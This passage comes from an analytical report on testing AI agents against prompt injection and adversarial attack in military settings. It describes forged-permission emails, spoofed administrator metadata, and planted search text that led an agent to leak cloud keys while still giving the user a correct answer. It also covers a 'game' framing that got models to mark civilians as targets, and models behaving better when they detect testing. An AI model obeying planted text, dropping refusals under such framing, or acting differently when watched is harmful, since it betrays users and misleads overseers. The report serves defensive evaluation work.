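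Gong and colleagues generate attack goals by starting with a correct answer and having a language model propose similar answers that are wrong or harmful. They then use both automatic checks and people to discard any that are acceptable. An army could do the same with its own reports, for instance by changing a grid reference, a unit's strength or the time of a sighting. It would need to generate its own goals because public benchmarks contain few military ones. AgentDojo's tasks are all civilian, and its attackers typically want to steal money or data.

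ASPIRE generates its own attack goals from the tools an agent can use, the records it can alter and the private information it might reveal. For an agent that can task drones, these goals would probably include sending a drone to the wrong place. ASPIRE might well miss the goal of leaving a fuel depot out of a summary, because an omission uses no tool and reveals nothing. It could also easily miss slow effects. An enemy might want every estimate of its strength to be slightly low for a month, with no single report wrong enough to count as an error. People who know how the army uses its reports would have to supply goals like these.

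A target may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Google considers this possibility in its Gemini 4 report.

### Whether agents will always be open to injection

More kinds of attack, stronger attackers and better lists of goals would make testing more thorough, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some attacks would remain possible even if testers found every weakness. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, under which a flow of information is appropriate if it suits its context. The context includes who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and the terms on which it is shared. In their view, a prompt injection is a lie about one of these things. If an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it, the request is dangerous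 if the approval is false, and removing instructions from the email would not show whether it is.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian rely on three premises:

- A useful agent must sometimes act on what outside text claims.
- The agent cannot check all such claims before it has to decide.
- An attacker can make a false claim look exactly like a true one.

Suppose two situations look identical to the agent, including everything it has verified, but the action is appropriate in one and based on a claim an attacker invented in the other. The agent must act with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. Training can change *p*, but it cannot bring both probabilities below 50 per cent.

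The agent can avoid every such attack by setting *p* to zero, but this may do more damage than the attacks would. Suppose one in 1,000 of these identical-looking requests is hostile, and acting on a hostile one does 100 times as much damage as blocking a genuine one. Blocking all 1,000 would do 999 units of damage, and acting on all of them would do 100. A sensible commander would let the agent act and accept that the hostile request will succeed. That choice would be harder to justify if the enemy noticed and sent more hostile requests.

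The proof is sound, but how far it applies to a real system depends on its premises. The first premise is hard to avoid for an agent that processes requests or intelligence. Whether the second holds depends on the system. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not shown that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and that a trusted check can remove the ambiguity. An army can authenticate orders from its own headquarters with digital signatures, but it has no such check for a captured report. A signature would prove only that the enemy wrote the report, possibly to mislead.

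The third premise is plausible for a single document but weaker for a body of evidence, because a forged report has to be consistent with the other documents and with any evidence from drones and prisoners. The argument would also apply to a human clerk, who cannot tell a perfect forgery from a genuine letter either. It therefore shows that deception will always be possible when no further checks are available, but not that a model must always obey a command merely because it appears in a document, which is what most researchers mean by prompt injection.

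Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support the argument with an attack on an email assistant. An attacker model wrote emails and revised them using a judge's comments, with up to three series of 15 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7 per cent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67 per cent for unoptimised emails. It most often forged an earlier message in which the user seemed to give permission. Without further changes, the best emails also worked 89.3 per cent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 63.3 per cent on GPT-5.4.

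The setting favoured the attacker, which knew the system prompt. That prompt told the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user. Software could have exposed many of the forgeries by looking for the quoted message in the user's sent mail. The experiment therefore shows that the models accepted claims too readily, but not that true claims were impossible to tell from false ones.

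Newer models are also harder to attack. In tests by He and colleagues, two older automated attackers that had done well against Gemini 2.5 Flash each succeeded in no more than 0.7 per cent of tests on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Haiku 5.5 resisted nearly all the attacks that Damianakis and Psounis tried. Developers can also train a model to resist a new kind of attack once someone finds it, as OpenAI did with faked reasoning.

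Better judgement accounts for some of the improvement. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents emails that combined a request the user had authorised with one the user had not. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised request in 65 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 in 34 per cent. When the user stated plainly that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rate fell to 12 per cent for GPT-5.2 and zero for GPT-5.4.

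Falling success rates are weaker evidence that a model can resist new attacks. On the same Gemini model where the older attackers almost always failed, about half of ASPIRE's tests on AgentDojo succeeded. The comparison is uneven because ASPIRE could choose the user's request and the harmful consequence, while the older attackers had to work with fixed ones. An enemy cannot usually choose what an officer asks an agent to do. Still, the older attackers' near-zero success rates did not mean that the model was safe from injection.

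Another way to limit the harm is to restrict what an agent may do, whatever it reads. Damianakis and Psounis took injections that had worked on an unprotected agent and replayed them against three defences of this kind. Between 2.6 and 8.3 per cent worked again, and an attacker who adapted to the defences would probably do better. The defences also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument implies such a loss, although more precise rules might recover part of it.

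## From a tested model to a fielded military system

Most published tests attack a model inside a benchmark. In a fielded system, the model is surrounded by other software, people and equipment. Some of these protect it and others give an enemy more to attack, so the attack success rate measured on the model alone can be higher or lower than the rate for the whole system. In the simulated kitchen, for example, giving each robot its own call to the same model mostly stopped an injection from spreading.

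### Rehearsing on a copy, then attacking the real system

The clearest public example of an automated attack carrying over from simulation to a live system is GPT-Red's attack on the vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods within a budget. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent. Wallace and colleagues regard attacking a real system whose model and software the attacker knows only partly as the ultimate test of a red-teamer.

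GPT-Red tried many messages in the simulation. The attack it used on the live agent included fabricated metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The attack may have worked so well on the live agent because it exploits how the agent decides whom to trust, which a simulation can reproduce without matching the real machine's stock or customers. This also suggests an easy remedy, which is to have ordinary software check the sender's real account before letting the agent change a price.

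Three successes in three attempts are weak evidence of a high success rate. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with a true success rate of 37 per cent would succeed in all three about one time in 20. These attempts were not independent, because all three goals involved the same agent and probably the same trick, which weakens the evidence further. The result shows that such an attack can transfer to a live system, but gives little idea how often it would.

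An enemy's home-made simulation would probably be less accurate than the one OpenAI supplied, and even professional testers simplify. On the benchmark IPI Arena, as Damianakis and Psounis explain, a language model simulates the tools by making up their replies to the agent. If a military agent sent a drone request with a grid reference in the wrong format, the real tasking software would probably reject it. The language model might accept it, and the test would then record a hijack that could not happen in the field. The test could also miss a hijack that is possible in the field, if the real system has a tool or a shared memory that the testers left out.

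### Defences around the model

Developers usually add defences outside the model, such as filters for injections, rules about which tools an agent may use, and requests for human approval. Wallace and colleagues left these out when they tested OpenAI's models on the replica of the public contest. They say the omission made the success rates higher than a real attacker would achieve.

A filter reads the hostile text, so an attacker may get past it by changing the wording. Wording can matter a great deal. Damianakis and Psounis cite one experiment in which presenting the same data leak differently raised its success rate on GPT-4o from zero to as much as 100 per cent. A rule about tools works differently, because it applies to what the agent tries to do. Let *A* be the set of actions that the software permits during a task, and let *a\** be the attacker's chosen action. Then

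P(hijack) = P(the model attempts *a\**) if *a\** is in *A*, and 0 otherwise.

Better wording can make the model more likely to attempt a forbidden action, but it cannot add that action to *A*, the set of actions the rules permit. The defence therefore limits damage by design. It still depends on choosing *A* well, because it does nothing against a harmful action that the rules permit.

One of GPT-Red's attacks shows how it could help to let an agent contact only approved addresses. A user asked an agent running GPT-5.3-Codex how much one item in Apple's accounts changed between 2006 and 2007. GPT-Red planted text in a search result, and the agent sent a file of cloud-computing access keys to the attacker's address. The agent then gave the user the correct answer, $0.8 billion, so the user would have had no reason for suspicion. If the software had restricted the agent to approved addresses,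 the upload would have failed however persuasive the planted text was.

Other designs separate data from commands. In CaMeL, one model plans the task from the user's request, without seeing any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks it against a policy before each action. A hostile document can therefore supply a false value but not add a step to the plan. *AutoDojo* notes that CaMeL and a similar defence, ROPE, are immune to reworded injections as long as their policies are correct. A tester who only rewords injections will therefore learn little about these defences, and would learn more by searching for harmful actions that the policies allow.

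#### What correct policies can and cannot prevent

The condition that policies be correct is hard to meet in intelligence work. In the invented example of the forty captured documents, the agent's job includes reading coordinates in those documents and drafting requests for drones to look there. If a policy allowed the agent to use these coordinates, the forged report could cause a drone to be sent to the quarry. Banning them would prevent this but would also stop the agent from doing its job.

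The policy could still prevent the agent from emailing the summary to an outsider or deleting the other documents, even if the forged report contained instructions to do so. It could also require an officer to approve every request, as the invented system does. But the officer would need a reason to doubt the quarry, and the agent would not give one by quoting a plausible supply report.

Rules about tools and the separation of data from commands work better against attacks that hijack an agent than against attacks that mislead it. Rules about tools give no protection when the enemy only wants a summary to leave out a fuel depot, since an omission uses no tool. Separating data from commands may help a little, because a forged report can no longer give the agent orders, but the model that reads the documents could still be misled about what matters in them.

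#### Replaying AutoPI's attacks

Damianakis and Psounis replayed AutoPI's successful attacks against three defences of this general kind. They chose one injection for each of the 670 AgentDojo scenarios that AutoPI had broken and ran it once, unchanged, with each defence. The comparison below covers the 351 scenarios that all three defences support. The attack counts are calculated from the percentages.

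| Defence | Main idea | Attacks that worked again |
|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Updates its rules during the task and isolates injected text | 2.6% (9 of 351) |
| Progent | Controls which tools the agent may use, and how | 7.7% (27 of 351) |
| ROPE | Enforces policies based on where data came from | 8.3% (29 of 351) |

These rates are lower bounds on what AutoPI could achieve against the defended agents, because it could not revise failed attacks and the experiment replayed each scenario only once. The experiment also does not show which defence is best, because DRIFT's rules may have clashed more often with the particular injections AutoPI found.

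*AutoDojo*, an attacker that adapts, brought success rates back up against most of the defences that had stopped a fixed attack, but its success rate against these three defences stayed below 10 per cent. That is encouraging, although AutoDojo is not the strongest attacker available, and a state could also study the rules themselves for gaps.

These defences lower ordinary performance by 18 to 32 percentage points, which would matter in practice. Suppose a supply unit's agent normally handles 80 requests out of 100, and a defence reduces this to 55. Staff would have to do the extra 25 by hand, and a busy unit might switch the defence off. *AutoDojo* found a smaller drop for Progent, at most 7 points, and found that CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, caused the largest drop on four of the five models it tried. The difference between the two sets of Progent results suggests that the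 drop depends heavily on the model and the set-up, so an army would have to measure it on its own tasks.

#### Combining a resistant model with a defence

Damianakis and Psounis argue that a leading model trained to resist injection is already better protected than most models with a published defence added. They point out that none of their attackers succeeded in more than 6.2 per cent of scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5, while several published defences had failed at least 95 per cent of the time under adaptive attack. The attackers and numbers of attempts differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

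The only way to know how often attacks would beat both the model and the defence is to test the complete system. If 6.2 per cent of scenarios can be broken on the model and 8.3 per cent of working attacks get past the defence, multiplying the two gives a combined rate of about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that attacks which fool the model are no more likely than the replayed ones to get past the defence. An enemy who rehearsed against both at once would select the attacks that beat both, so the true rate could be much higher.

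### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the combination of model, system prompt, tools and defences that was tested. Changing any of them can make the system more or less vulnerable to attack, so the result may no longer hold.

New models often resist old attacks better than earlier models do. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on several OpenAI models that were not used in that training. The attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models as on the later ones. But an update can also introduce a weakness. Early versions of Claude Opus 5.5, for example, became more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted in.

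A more capable model could be easier to hijack because it can do more of the tasks an attacker might set. Damianakis and Psounis estimated the highest success rate that any attacker could expect by giving the agent the attacker's task openly, as though its user had asked for it. If the agent failed in all 50 runs, they took this as a sign that it could not do the task, so an injection would probably fail too. A weak agent may therefore appear to resist attacks when it simply can't do the tasks, and the same attacks may start to work on a replacement that can.

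Changes to the prompt can matter as much. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, one plain sentence about approval was enough to stop GPT-5.4 from taking one kind of unauthorised action. Someone who later removed that sentence to shorten the prompt could undo the improvement without touching the model. New tools also add to the harmful actions an agent can take, so an agent that can send email poses a different security problem from one that can only summarise it.

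The Pentagon has been changing its systems quickly. After GenAI.mil added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, test results for Gemini alone no longer covered the whole portal. The Marine Corps has used Maven more widely since October, which brings new users, documents and tasks to that platform even if the software stays the same. With a 30-day deadline for adopting new frontier models, tests of the old ones will soon be out of date.

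Suppose a portal offers three models, each with five standard prompts and four sets of tools, for a total of 60 combinations. AutoPI's full sweep of AgentDojo took 23 hours on five graphics processors, so 60 such sweeps would take about 58 days on the same equipment, nearly twice the 30-day limit. The short version would take roughly two weeks. More processors would shorten both, and a tester could run the short version on every combination and save the full sweep for those with the most dangerous tools. Setting up realistic scenarios and checking the judge would take additional time, much of it human labor.

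Replaying stored attacks is quicker still, and any that work on the new system reveal a problem. But the system may still be vulnerable to new attacks even if every old one fails. OpenAI found this when GPT-Red succeeded in scenarios on GPT-5.6 where the contest's human attacks had failed.

Testers also need to know when a change has happened. A commercial provider can alter or withdraw a hosted model, so Damianakis and Psounis record the version and date of each one. An army that runs its own copy of an open-weight model controls when it is updated, but a unit that reaches a commercial model through a portal depends on the provider to announce updates.

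### The medical chatbot exercise

There is much less public evidence from military tests. One of the few with published results used people instead of automated attackers. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ran it with the non-profit Humane Intelligence to test language models for military medicine, and announced the results in January 2025. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tried three popular models for two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported over 800 findings.

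The office counted potential vulnerabilities and biases as findings, so a finding was closer to a listed fault than to a successful enemy attack. Participants averaged about four findings each, but estimating how often the models failed would also require the number of attempts. Several people may have reported the same weakness, so the total doesn't measure how many different weaknesses there were.

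Clinicians were a good choice of participants because they can recognise advice that sounds sensible but would harm a patient. The model judges in Ghafouri's study often missed such errors. Participants wrote to the models directly, so the exercise tested what ordinary or hostile users might encounter. It did not simulate an outsider planting text in a patient's record.

The office also planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products. It could then cheaply reuse the clinicians' work to test each new model, but the benchmarks would have the usual drawbacks of static test sets.

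### SABER and battlefield machines

DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is the most ambitious public attempt to attack military AI under field conditions. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, researchers have known how to manipulate AI through its inputs since at least 2014, but nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

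DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains why laboratory results may not carry over to the field. Researchers usually control all the data and can inspect the AI's internal workings. An enemy may have neither advantage, and weather, distance and movement can spoil an attack that worked indoors. But a real enemy can also combine methods that researchers study separately.

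#### Combining four kinds of attack

SABER combines physical attacks, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. A physical attack might use a printed patch, designed with adversarial AI, that makes a camera misidentify an object. A cyber attack might break into a drone's sensor and corrupt its images so that the drone cannot recognise its target. Electronic warfare interferes with signals. An attack is within SABER's scope only if it makes the AI fail, which excludes breaking into the other side's command post for its own sake.

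Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, lists eight points where an enemy could interfere:

- the environment, to poison the training data
- the sensors
- the link that carries sensor data
- the stored data
- the model itself
- the feed of data to the model in use
- the model's answers, which an enemy could probe to learn about the model or recreate its training data
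- the scene in front of the sensors, where an enemy could place a patch or a hidden trigger

Most of the attacks discussed so far correspond to the sixth item or the last one. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that security work had been "overly focused on the model" and that testers had to consider everything involved in building and using it.

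#### A ground vehicle and a drone

The programme has two exercises. In the first, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross rough terrain to a destination while the red team tries to slow it down by interfering with what it perceives. The vehicle may carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, laser scanners and radar, so an attack that works on one sensor may not work on the others. In the second, the red team tries to make a drone with rotors fail its mission, which the drone uses AI to finish when jamming has cut it off from its operator. A successful attack would be particularly serious because the operator might be unable to correct the drone.

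Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments, with time in between to improve the attacks. The red team will work with different levels of access, which DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists as white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box". The last seems to mean almost no access, which is close to the position of an enemy outside a closed network. DARPA may also give the red team a substitute system to practise on. If it publishes the results for each level of access, they could show how much less effective an attack is on the real target than on a good copy, which the vending-machine test could not measure.

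Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. A large *R* means that the team did a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. DARPA wants *R* to rise by 20 per cent between the first and third experiments of each exercise, and hopes for 40 per cent by the fourth.

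This measure can rise even when an attack does no more to degrade the vehicle's performance. Suppose a vehicle normally averages 20 kilometres an hour and an attack slows it to 12, so *P* is 0.6. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, *R* is about 2.14. If the team then learns to produce the same attack in half the time, *R* rises by 22 per cent to about 2.61, although the vehicle is no slower than before. The programme could therefore reach its main target without finding any new weakness. Faster attacks matter in a war, but a commander who wants to know whether the vehicle will arrive needs to see *P* separately.

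The presentation also calls 1/*R* a stand-in for operational security risk. But as defined, 1/*R* falls when attacks require fewer resources and do more damage, so it behaves more like a measure of the system's resistance. Readers of any future results would need to check whether a higher value means more risk or less.

#### The role of automation

People will carry out the attacks, but SABER aims to automate part of the planning. In the final version, an AI agent would receive information about a system and recommend which attack methods and tools to use. Dreadnode's library has a similar planning agent, which also chooses from a large collection of attacks. But SABER's agent would choose between attacks such as a printed patch and a corrupted data link, and testing each choice would mean driving or flying a real machine. It could not make 500 attempts at each scenario, as AutoPI does. Most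 of the search would have to take place in simulation, and the field tests would show whether the simulation was good enough.

SABER leaves out language models. DARPA says the programme concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, and that the drones will probably carry small models of this kind, though experience with language models is likely to have "some relevance". Most public research attacks language models, but not in real military systems like the ones SABER will attack. So neither SABER nor this research will show how often a forged document fools an AI agent doing intelligence work in the field.

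#### Results so far

DARPA presented the programme in March 2025 and planned for it to last 24 months. BAE Systems later received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million contract (Kitware, 2026). Kitware leads the work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests. If its contract began around then, the work will continue into 2028.

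No results from the exercises appear to be public, and some may never be. SABER handles secret material, and its contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish. These restrictions are reasonable, since a detailed account of how to stop a military vehicle would help an enemy, but they also mean that outsiders may be unable to check the programme's conclusions.

### Vals AI's test of target identification

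In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a study of whether commercial models would help select military targets. The study describes three tests, which covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

For the first test, the researchers built a three-dimensional computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine that included trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances. They placed nearly 200 camera views in it and asked the models to mark targets in images from attack and observation drones. In the second test, a model reported whether it could see people in a series of drone images. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result.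 The third test used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

The models usually complied. In the drone images, they often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. In the second test, most continued after seeing casualties. In one run, GPT-6 Astra worked through all 30 locations and was shown images of the aftermath after 20 of its reports. In the third test, many models marked the school, which a real American strike had hit in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians, most of them children. No separate safety filter blocked any request.

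When a model refused, the researchers told it that it was playing a game. *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra selected at least one target 6 per cent of the time without the game story and 92 per cent with it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 36 to 82 per cent. These percentages include legitimate targets, such as armoured vehicles, so they measure willingness to take part, not how often a model chose civilians.

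This is a test of refusal, and it reveals almost nothing about hijacking, because the user, not an outsider, tells the model that it is playing a game. The distinction matters especially for an army, which may want a model to identify lawful targets and will regard a refusal as a fault. Developers of military models try to reduce such refusals. Vals AI worries most about misuse by others, especially non-state armed groups.

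The study is still relevant to military testing in two ways. First, some models marked ambulances and a school even when nobody was attacking the models. A tester who planted a false sign to make a model mark an ambulance would therefore need to compare the results with runs without the sign. Second, a short story about a game changed GPT-6 Astra's behaviour almost completely. A military developer could cause a similar change by accident, for instance by writing a system prompt that describes a task as an exercise, and earlier test results would then no longer apply. An injection test would be needed to show whether an outsider could produce the same effect with planted text.

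Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models found targets, whether they followed the law of armed conflict, or how they would perform in American military systems. It also did not ask them to decide on strikes, which they typically refuse to do. In a real system, a marked image would go through other software and people before a weapon was used. The study shows that the model alone may not provide much protection if those checks fail.

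### Who checks the results

A vendor has reason to present its product as secure, and a programme office has reason to want it in service on time. Independent testers are meant to correct for both incentives. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that the Pentagon has adopted language models much faster than anyone has learned to test them for real-world risks. It adds that the leading AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or support for military decisions.

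Based on the public record, the criticism is fair. OpenAI's work on GPT-Red is thorough, but its attack goals are civilian. Classified tests may already use military goals. But these tests would not fully answer the critics, because people outside the department could not tell whether the attackers were strong or the judge was accurate.

The Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, is responsible for independent checking. Congress created the director's office in 1983 to oversee realistic tests of weapons and other equipment. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, criticised the decision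 as damaging to military oversight.

The cut has not necessarily made AI tests worse, because the military services and DARPA do much of the testing and software can take over some repetitive work. But automation also creates work for overseers, who have to decide whether the scenarios are realistic, label enough results to check the judge, and notice when a vendor has tested an earlier version of the system. SIGNAL Media reports that SABER also counted on the office as a partner. If SABER's methods succeed, the smaller office will have more kinds of tests to supervise.

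NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI, and Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI that November. Both documents set expectations for testing, but neither reports how any particular system performed under attack. Shared tests would be especially valuable where allies use the same model, since a forged document that worked against one army's system might work against the others' systems. Each country would still have to test its own prompts, tools and permissions.
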